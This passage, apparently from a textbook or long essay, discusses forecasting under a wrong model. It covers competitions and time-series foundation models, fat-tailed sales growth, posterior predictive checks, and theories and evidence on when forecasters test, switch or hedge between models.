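Forecasting competitions test methods on series that the entrants haven't seen in full. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a simple average of three standard smoothing methods. The winner, which beat that average by almost 10%, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing. It estimated a level and seasonal pattern for each series separately but shared the network's weights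 across many series. In the M5 competition of 2020, on 42,840 series of Walmart sales, the winner used machine learning on data pooled across products and beat the best standard benchmark by more than 20%, though most teams failed to beat that benchmark.

Both winners learned from many series at once, as the analyst at the large bank could. Researchers have since gone further and trained one model on a huge collection of unrelated series, then applied it to new series without fitting it to them. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) found in *Chronos* that such a model was about as accurate on 27 new datasets as models trained on those datasets. *Chronos-2* (2025) also accepts a group of related series as input, so an analyst could give it one firm's history together with its competitors'. Such a model lets her use a non-linear rule without a century of data from her own firm, but good average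 accuracy across many datasets doesn't guarantee good forecasts after a firm's most extreme years.

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022), in *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?*, concluded that non-linearity was the most valuable thing machine learning added to standard methods, even though macroeconomic series are short and few, which might seem to favor linear rules. The gains from non-linearity came mainly in periods of high uncertainty and financial stress. Comparisons with surveys are less informative about the value of non-linearity. Boeck (2023), in *Belief Distortions in Risk Premia*, reports that machine-learning forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, beat survey forecasts by a wide margin, but a good linear rule might have beaten the surveys too.

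### When extreme years matter most

For sales growth, the small average loss conceals very different losses in ordinary and extreme years. Using the one-observation rules from the earlier worked example, this text calculates how much the linear rule adds to the expected squared error after different years:

| Growth this year | Extra squared error | As a share of the unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
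| 1 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 58% |

If the analyst plans routine production, she can use the linear rule for decades and hardly notice its errors. But a bank deciding how much to lend a firm after the firm's best year ever needs a forecast in the situation where the rule is worst. So does an investor who trades after extreme news, as the reversals in share prices suggest.

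Some decisions depend on the probability of extreme shocks rather than on the point forecast. Suppose two insurers face independent shocks that average zero, with a tail exponent of 2.53. One believes the shocks are Gaussian and the other knows their true distribution. Both forecast zero every year, so their squared errors are identical. Each wants enough reserves to cover its losses in all but one year in 1,000. The first sets aside 3.1 standard deviations and the second about 6.2. The first insurer's reserves will run out about five times as often as it planned.

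If the insurers wanted to cover only 99 years in 100, they would hold almost the same reserves. The Gaussian assumption is therefore more harmful when a decision depends on rarer, more extreme events.

*Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (2026) compares two models whose ranking depends on the measure. The Gaussian model scored better on QLIKE, a common measure of the accuracy of volatility forecasts, with 0.9998 against 1.0057 for the Student-t model (lower is better). But each model also set a limit that observations should have crossed 1% of the time. They crossed the Student-t model's limit 1.37% of the time and the Gaussian model's 2.00% of the time, so a risk manager who chose the Gaussian model for its better QLIKE score would have had twice as many breaches as she expected.

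In Delle Monache and Petrella's inflation forecasts, the two AR(1) versions were also equally accurate one quarter ahead, but only the Student-t version gave realistic probabilities. The Gaussian version's ranges were too wide in most quarters because a few extreme quarters had inflated its volatility estimate. On the log score, which is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what happened, the Student-t version averaged −1.63 and the Gaussian −2.49.

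That gap is suspiciously large, because when the researchers fitted both versions to the whole sample, the log likelihoods differed by only about 0.09 per quarter, a tenth as much. On a score less sensitive to extremes, the Gaussian version did slightly better, at 1.12 against 1.14 (lower is better). The calibration tests are more convincing, since they reject the Gaussian version but not the other.

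Delle Monache and Petrella found that realistic probabilities for inflation required both a fat-tailed error distribution and an updating rule that gives less weight to outliers. Without that updating rule, each extreme quarter still distorted the estimates for the quarters after it. An analyst who wants better estimates of rare risks may therefore need to do more than attach fatter tails to the errors of her linear rule, which would leave her forecasts unchanged.

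## Whether forecasters notice a wrong model and leave it

The analyst can't learn that her family of models is wrong by refitting it. To find out, she has to test it against her own record or compare it with a rival. She can also hedge by never becoming fully convinced of any one model, whatever the data. Theorists have worked out when each of these helps, and studies of analysts and laboratory subjects give some idea of what people do.

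### Testing the family

The easiest test uses figures she already has. Suppose she collects 10,000 firm-years of forecasts, all made with the best one-observation linear rule from the worked example. Under this rule, a revision is close to 0.13 times the latest year's growth, so a revision of 0.4 follows growth of about 3. If the estimated sales process is right, a rough calculation gives the results below. The last two rows multiply each error by the sign of the revision, so a positive number means underreaction.

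| What she checks | Expected result | Standard error, 10,000 firm-years | Standard error, one firm's 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| Slope of errors on revisions | About 0 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Average error after revisions up to 0.4 | +0.10 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| Average error after revisions beyond 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.09 | 1.5 |

If the linear forecaster checks only her average error, she sees nothing wrong. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues call theirs "on average rational". When a least-squares regression includes a constant, its errors on the data used to fit it average exactly zero, whatever process produced the data. The overall slope of errors on revisions is also about zero, so to find the problem she has to split the revisions by size, or plot errors against revisions and look for a bend. With 10,000 firm-years, both halves of the pattern stand out by about four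 standard errors or more (fewer if recessions hit many firms at once). With one firm's record, she would have about one large revision.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that Bayesians should run such tests routinely. Their method is the posterior predictive check. The forecaster fits her model, draws parameter values from her updated beliefs, and uses them to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. She repeats this many times. Then she picks a summary T of the data and asks how often the simulated data give a larger value than the real data y:

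$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

A tiny p means that the fitted model almost never produces data like the analyst's. For example, T could be the size of the largest growth rate, up or down. A Gaussian model fitted to 10,000 firm-years has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the largest value in a simulated data set is usually around 6. In data from the estimated sales process, it usually exceeds 20. No simulation would come close to that, so she would know that her shocks aren't Gaussian even if she hadn't thought of an alternative model.

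The check is weaker with only 30 years of data from one firm. If the data were Gaussian, the largest observation would be more than 2.9 estimated standard deviations from the average in about 5% of 30-year histories. Under the sales process, this happens in roughly a third of them, so about two in three analysts using this cutoff would accept a Gaussian model that they should reject.

The choice of T determines what a check can find. Suppose the analyst keeps her linear rule but gives it Student-t errors. Her simulations will now contain enormous growth rates, so the model will pass the check on the largest value, although her forecasts after extreme years are as bad as before. Only a T that measures errors after large revisions would reveal this. Gelman and Shalizi advise choosing a statistic that is sensitive to the mistake that would spoil the conclusion the forecaster cares about. They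 borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, in which passing counts as evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had the error been there. By that standard, checking that fitted errors average zero does not test the model.

They give an example of the same trap from research on social networks. Some fitted models produced two kinds of network, both very unlike the observed one, and matched it only when the two kinds were averaged. Researchers could see that these models were wrong before they had better ones.

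### Why a Bayesian would test at all

Many Bayesians think such tests have no place. They hold that the updated probabilities contain everything that can be learned from the data, and that a model can be rejected only in favor of another model. Gelman and Shalizi answer with an analogy from economics, in which a "principal" hires an "agent" whose interests differ from her own. The agent is the idealized Bayesian, often a piece of software, which treats it as certain that some model in its list is exactly true. The principal is the statistician who runs it and doesn't believe this. In social science, they say, she can usually be sure that every model on the list is false. The agent will find the closest model on the list, but she has to check for herself whether it is close enough.

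They add that the damage from a wrong model can range from none to profound. The purpose of a check is to learn how the model fails, since enough data will always show that it is false. In their own work on American elections, they began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect differ between states. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in Mississippi than in Connecticut. After the 2008 election the new model failed too, and they allowed non-linear patterns. They made these changes without ever calculating the probability that any of the models was true.

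An analyst who follows this method is no longer a dogmatic Bayesian. Bayes' rule allows her to calculate p, which is an ordinary probability within her model. But if she gave every other model a probability of zero, she could conclude from a p of one in a billion only that something very unlikely had happened. To drop the model, she must go outside Bayes' rule. Statisticians also disagree about how much power these checks have, because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it. Gelman's philosophy gives no formula for when a misfit is bad enough to act on, and he acknowledges that it is underdeveloped, according to a contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

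### Rules for switching

Economists have modelled rules for testing and replacing forecasting models to study which wrong models forecasters keep. In Cho and Kasa's *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), a forecaster has a fixed list of models and uses one at a time. She tests it statistically as data arrive, keeps it while it passes, and picks another from the list when it fails. If she adjusts the model's parameters slowly enough, she ends up using one model almost all the time.

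To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that the analyst's test rejects model A after 100 years on average and model B after 10, and that she chooses between them at random after each rejection. She then spends 100 years with A for every 10 with B, so she uses A 91% of the time. The model she uses most is the one that her test takes longest to reject, which need not be the true one. If she tests only average errors, she will keep her autoregression for life.

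Under other rules, a single surprise can lead a forecaster to reconsider her beliefs. In Ortoleva's 2012 model, the agent does this after an event to which she had given a probability below some threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a forecaster with Gaussian beliefs would reconsider them after a shock beyond 4.9 standard deviations. Shocks with the tail exponent estimated for sales growth are that large about once in 275 draws.

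In *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts*, Hong, Stein and Yu (2007) let people compare models, but only simple ones that use one variable at a time, while the true process depends on several. Imagine a firm whose sales depend equally on demand at home and abroad. An investor who watches only home demand does well until foreign demand starts to swing. After a run of bad forecasts, she notices that foreign demand would have predicted sales better over the same period, and she switches to watching only that. Share prices can then jump even though little has happened to the firm. Hong and colleagues use such shifts to explain predictable changes in volatility and in the returns on cheap and expensive stocks. The investor learns from her record, but she never reaches the truth because she never considers a model with both variables. An analyst who moves from an AR(2) to an AR(3) and back is doing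 much the same.

### When a wrong model survives a rival

The most general answer comes from Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*. The agent uses one model and keeps a rival in mind. At each date she calculates the Bayes factor, and she switches when it passes a threshold B:

$$\frac{P(\text{data so far} \mid \text{rival})}{P(\text{data so far} \mid \text{current model})} > B$$

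A high B makes the forecaster reluctant to switch models. She doesn't average the two models as a full Bayesian would. Ba defends this as realistic because people can't attach sensible probabilities to every theory of the world, and some theories, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy, can't sensibly be combined.

A model persists if there is some chance that the agent eventually sticks to it forever. Ba finds two conditions that a model must meet to persist against every possible rival, including the truth. In the long run, it must predict exactly the outcomes that the agent observes, given how she acts. Her initial beliefs must also assign a combined probability of more than 1/B to the parameter values that make it do so.

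The second condition is easiest to understand when the agent's actions don't affect the data. Let π be the initial probability that she gives, within her current model, to parameter values that match the true process. The current model then gives the data at least π times the probability that the truth gives them, so

$$\text{Bayes factor} \le \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{P(\text{data so far} \mid \text{rival})}{P(\text{data so far} \mid \text{truth})}$$

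The last ratio starts at one and doesn't grow on average, so by a standard result the chance that it ever passes a level c is at most 1/c. She therefore has at most a 1/(πB) chance of ever switching. If B is 20 and π is one half, that is 10%. If B is still 20 but π is below 5%, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A forecaster with a correct but vague model could then drop it because of early bad luck.

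A wrong model can predict everything a forecaster sees if her actions hide its mistakes. A shopkeeper who believes that nobody will pay more than $10 never charges $11. Her sales at $10 match her expectations, and she never collects the data that would favor another model. Ba finds that overconfidence can last this way, while underconfidence tends to correct itself. A simple wrong model can even be harder to abandon than the right one, because it has fewer parameters and so more initial belief on each.

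None of this applies to the sales analyst, because her forecasts don't change the firm's sales and a Gaussian autoregression doesn't predict the distribution she observes. If she keeps a fat-tailed rival in mind, the Bayes factor in its favor grows without limit, and Ba proves that a forecaster eventually drops such a Gaussian model, however high the threshold for switching. The wait grows much more slowly than the threshold. At the earlier estimate of 0.19 units of log odds per year, data on one firm's growth take the Bayes factor past 20 in about 16 years on average, and past a million in about 73.

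The forecaster can keep using her family of models forever only if she limits which rival models she considers. Ba also studies agents who won't give up a structural assumption, such as linearity or normality, and compare their model only with similar models that share it. The requirement for keeping a model is then much weaker, because it only has to fit better than these alternatives, and the agent doesn't need firm beliefs about the parameters. This is a less extreme form of the dogmatic prior. The forecaster compares models and would follow the evidence, but every model she considers is a linear rule with Gaussian shocks.

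### Evidence that she throws away

A forecaster could have the correct rival model in mind and still never switch to it, if she doesn't look at the data that would favour it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2020), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, describe an agent who pays attention only to data that are relevant under her current model. She discovers her mistake if even those data don't seem to fit the model. Otherwise the mistake can last forever.

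If the analyst believes in a Gaussian AR(1) and measures growth from a known average, she needs only three numbers to refit the model: the count of years, the sum of squared growth, and the sum of products of growth in neighbouring years. She could throw away the individual figures. But a hundred years of growth of 1 or −1, with no pattern in the signs, give a sum of squares of 100 and a sum of products near zero, and so do 99 years of zero growth and a single year of 10. Her three numbers would be almost the same after these very different histories, so nothing in them could lead her to suspect fat tails. She may well stop and wonder if she has to type in the 10 herself after decades of calm, but she wouldn't have that prompt if software updated the numbers automatically.

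Data from new sources may not help either. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies someone who is certain, and wrong, about the bias of a familiar source and learns about new sources by comparing them with it. Suppose that an analyst treats a company's own guidance as unbiased when it is actually 2 points too optimistic, and that the quantity she predicts and the noise in the guidance both have a variance of 1. The paper's formula implies that she will come to regard an unbiased new source as 1 point too pessimistic. Her forecasts will end up 1 point too high on average, whether she adds one unbiased source or fifty. In this case she could find the error simply by checking the guidance's average, which is 2 points higher than her model allows.

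### Hedging between wrong models

Testing a model and switching to another both take effort and judgement. Two recent papers show that a forecaster can protect herself from a wrong family of models without doing either, just by updating too little.

In the model of Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, two investors consider the same finite list of models. One uses Bayes' rule. The other moves only a fraction γ of the way from her old beliefs to the Bayesian ones:

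$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma)\times\text{old belief} + \gamma\times\text{Bayesian update}$$

In Massari's example, a market goes up or down with equal probability, but investors consider only two models, one with a 40% chance of going up and the other with a 70% chance. Both are wrong, though averaging them with two thirds of the weight on 40% and one third on 70% gives exactly 50%. A Bayesian nevertheless becomes certain of the 40% model, which is the closer of the two to the truth, as Berk's theorem predicts.

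To see how underreaction prevents this, suppose that both investors give the 70% model only a tiny weight. A rise multiplies the Bayesian's weight by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and a fall multiplies it by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Together, one rise and one fall leave 87.5% of the weight, so it shrinks toward zero. The other investor, with γ at 0.2, makes only a fifth of each change, so a rise multiplies her weight by 1.15 and a fall multiplies it by 0.9. Together they leave 103.5%, so the weight recovers and her forecast keeps moving around 50%. In this example, the weight recovers for any γ below two thirds.

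The underreacting investor forecasts much better than the Bayesian. The Bayesian's forecasts score about 0.020 log units per period below the truth, while the underreacting investor's score about 0.004 below it, by a rough calculation. If both have logarithmic utility, their relative wealth follows their relative accuracy, so after 1,000 periods the Bayesian's wealth relative to the underreacting investor's has shrunk by a factor in the millions. Massari proves that the underreacting investor can never fall that far behind the Bayesian. On any sequence of outcomes, the probability the underreacting investor gave to the data is at least the probability the Bayesian gave to them, multiplied by the smallest initial weight raised to the power 1/γ. Here that multiplier is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If one of the models is true, the underreacting investor learns it too, and her caution causes only a small,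 limited loss of accuracy.

The advantage disappears when no mixture beats the best single model. An investor who allows every chance between 40% and 70% already has 50% on her list, and Bayesian updating will converge on it. Massari's reasons for not adding the mixtures to the list are that this slows learning, that some models, such as a regression and a forest algorithm, can't be mixed, and that a Bayesian sees no need for it because she is certain the truth is already on her list. The last reason is the best one, because many forecasters do average the probabilities from a regression and a forest, using estimated weights, but only if they already distrust both models.

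Bervoets, Faure and Renou go further in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. They let γ shrink as data accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations. The forecaster's predictions then settle on the mixture closest to the truth, as if she had put every possible mixture on her list from the start. If the truth is a mixture of her wrong models, she learns it exactly. (With a constant γ her predictions keep moving around the best mixture, but stay closer to it the smaller γ is.)

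Underreaction protects the forecaster only if she keeps some of her old belief after each observation, and discounting the evidence isn't enough. An earlier version of the paper contrasts this rule with one that raises the evidence to a power γ below one before applying it. Under the second rule, one rise and one fall in Massari's example would multiply the neglected weight by 0.875 to the power γ, which is always below one, so the weight still vanishes, only later.

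The sales analyst might be able to use this approach because, as Bervoets and colleagues point out, mixtures of Gaussians can approximate any distribution. In an invented example, she considers two Gaussian models for shocks, a calm one with a standard deviation of 0.7 and a wild one with a standard deviation of 3. In truth, 95% of shocks are calm and 5% are wild. A Bayesian who believes that a single model describes all shocks will settle on the calm one and put the chance of a shock beyond 5 at about one in a trillion. The cautious updater will approach the true mixture of the two models and put the chance at about one in 200, which is correct.

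That would help her set aside reserves, but her forecast would still be a straight line, because a mixture of straight lines with fixed weights is a straight line. To get the curve, she would have to mix descriptions of pairs of successive years, so that growth of 10 this year makes the wild description, with its low persistence, more likely. But the theorem assumes independent observations with finitely many possible values, and these pairs overlap and aren't independent, so its guarantee wouldn't apply.

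These results weaken a common argument for the dogmatic forecaster, that she at least processes her data in the best possible way. No rule can do much better than Bayes' rule in the long run if the truth is among her models. Otherwise, Bayes' rule finds only the best single model, and a rule that looks like a bias can forecast better forever. Coherence, the remaining argument for the Bayesian, doesn't clearly favour her either. Massari's cautious investor plans ahead for her own updating, so nobody can exploit inconsistencies in her bets. Her beliefs about whole sequences are the same as those of a Bayesian with a different and much stranger list of models.

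### What analysts do

The earlier finding that experienced analysts make the same pattern of errors as new ones is the most direct evidence on whether analysts stop using the linear rule. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues, who compared analysts at four levels of experience, call this "limited evidence of learning".

This result appears to favour dogmatism, but an open-minded analyst with too little data would look the same here. An analyst who follows 15 firms for 20 years sees 300 firm-years. By the earlier estimates, that is more than enough to reveal fat tails but too little to reveal the non-linear forecasting rule. Years on the job are also a poor measure of evidence seen, because newcomers can read old data and copy their seniors' methods. The result does count against the idea that analysts gradually discover the non-linear rule by themselves.

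Pandes (2013) reports that analysts who make extreme revisions appear overconfident, especially about firms whose prospects are hard to judge. The experienced ones are more overconfident than the inexperienced, which is worse than no learning. If growing confidence makes analysts less willing to look for mistakes, their behavior is closer to dogmatism than to slow learning.

Studies of earnings forecasts, by contrast, find signs of learning. Analysts' errors in one quarter tend to resemble those of the quarter before. Markov and Tamayo (2003), in *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors*, simulated analysts who don't know the parameters of the earnings process and learn them rationally, and compared them with analysts who hold a dogmatic belief, such as that earnings follow a seasonal random walk (they equal those of the same quarter last year plus noise). The pattern in real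 errors fitted rational learning better. This is evidence against one crude kind of dogmatism but not against the kind in the defence, since a forecaster can learn her parameters rationally and still rule out other families of models completely.

Linnainmaa, Torous and Yae consider analysts who suspect that their model is wrong and choose forecasts that will hold up reasonably well if it is. They estimate that this caution explains about 60% of the correlation between successive errors. Differences in analysts' average errors and mistakes about the persistence of earnings growth explain the rest. Analysts seem to learn some features of the earnings process and not others, and the correlation shrinks as a firm ages but doesn't disappear. If this is right, many analysts already follow the spirit of Gelman and Shalizi's advice by using a model without believing it, and their predictable errors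 come partly from guarding against the model being wrong.

One reason to be careful with all of this evidence is that published forecasts may not match what forecasters believe. Companies report small positive earnings surprises far more often than small negative ones, and Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, attribute about 66% of the imbalance to analysts who deliberately revise their earnings forecasts too little. In the same reports, these analysts change their price targets and recommendations in the direction of the news, so they have evidently understood it. Some of the underreaction to ordinary sales news could also be deliberate, although it is hard to see why anyone would deliberately overreact to extreme news.

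Forecasters' attention also varies. Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2018), in *Expectation Formation Following Large Unexpected Shocks*, matched individual economic forecasts with natural disasters in 54 countries. Forecasters relied much less on stale information after a large, unexpected disaster, which suggests that inattention explains part of their usual slowness to update. They pay more attention after large shocks, which is when a linear rule is least accurate.

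### What people do in experiments

An experimenter can give people far more feedback than any analyst gets. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, used a problem that most people get wrong. A project has a 15% chance of being a success, and a test of it is right 80% of the time. If the test is positive, how likely is success? Many people answer 80%, because they ignore the low starting chance. The right answer is

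$$\frac{0.15\times0.8}{0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.2} \approx 41\%$$

Participants faced the problem 200 times and saw after each round whether the project had succeeded. Anyone who counted would have found that positive tests were wrong more often than right, yet many participants' estimates stayed far from 41%. People who hadn't been told the 15% and the 80%, and so couldn't use them to work out a wrong answer they felt confident in, learned more from the same feedback. Esponda and colleagues conclude that a wrong mental model makes people sure of their first answer, so they pay less attention to the evidence.

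This behavior is both dogmatic and inattentive, and it fits the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues well. It is hard to excuse as slow learning, because the data were plentiful, the task was simple, and the people who knew less did better. An analyst who has learned to think in autoregressions may be in the same position as the participants who knew the numbers.

People do better when they have to learn about the outliers themselves. In *Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response* (d'Acremont and Bossaerts, 2016), participants in a brain scanner tracked a moving target. In one condition, fat-tailed noise sometimes threw the target far off for a moment. In the other, the jumps were just as frequent and visible, but permanent. Participants should ignore the outlier in the first condition and follow it in the second. An analyst faces the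 same choice after a year of extraordinary growth.

Participants who faced temporary outliers at first overreacted to them and then corrected too little. They improved significantly with practice, so they weren't dogmatic about the kind of noise they faced. But they never became as good or as quick as they were with permanent jumps, which suggests that treating a huge observation as noise takes continued effort even for someone who has learned to do it. Unlike analysts, they also had the advantage of seeing within moments whether an outlier would last, and soon having another to practise on.
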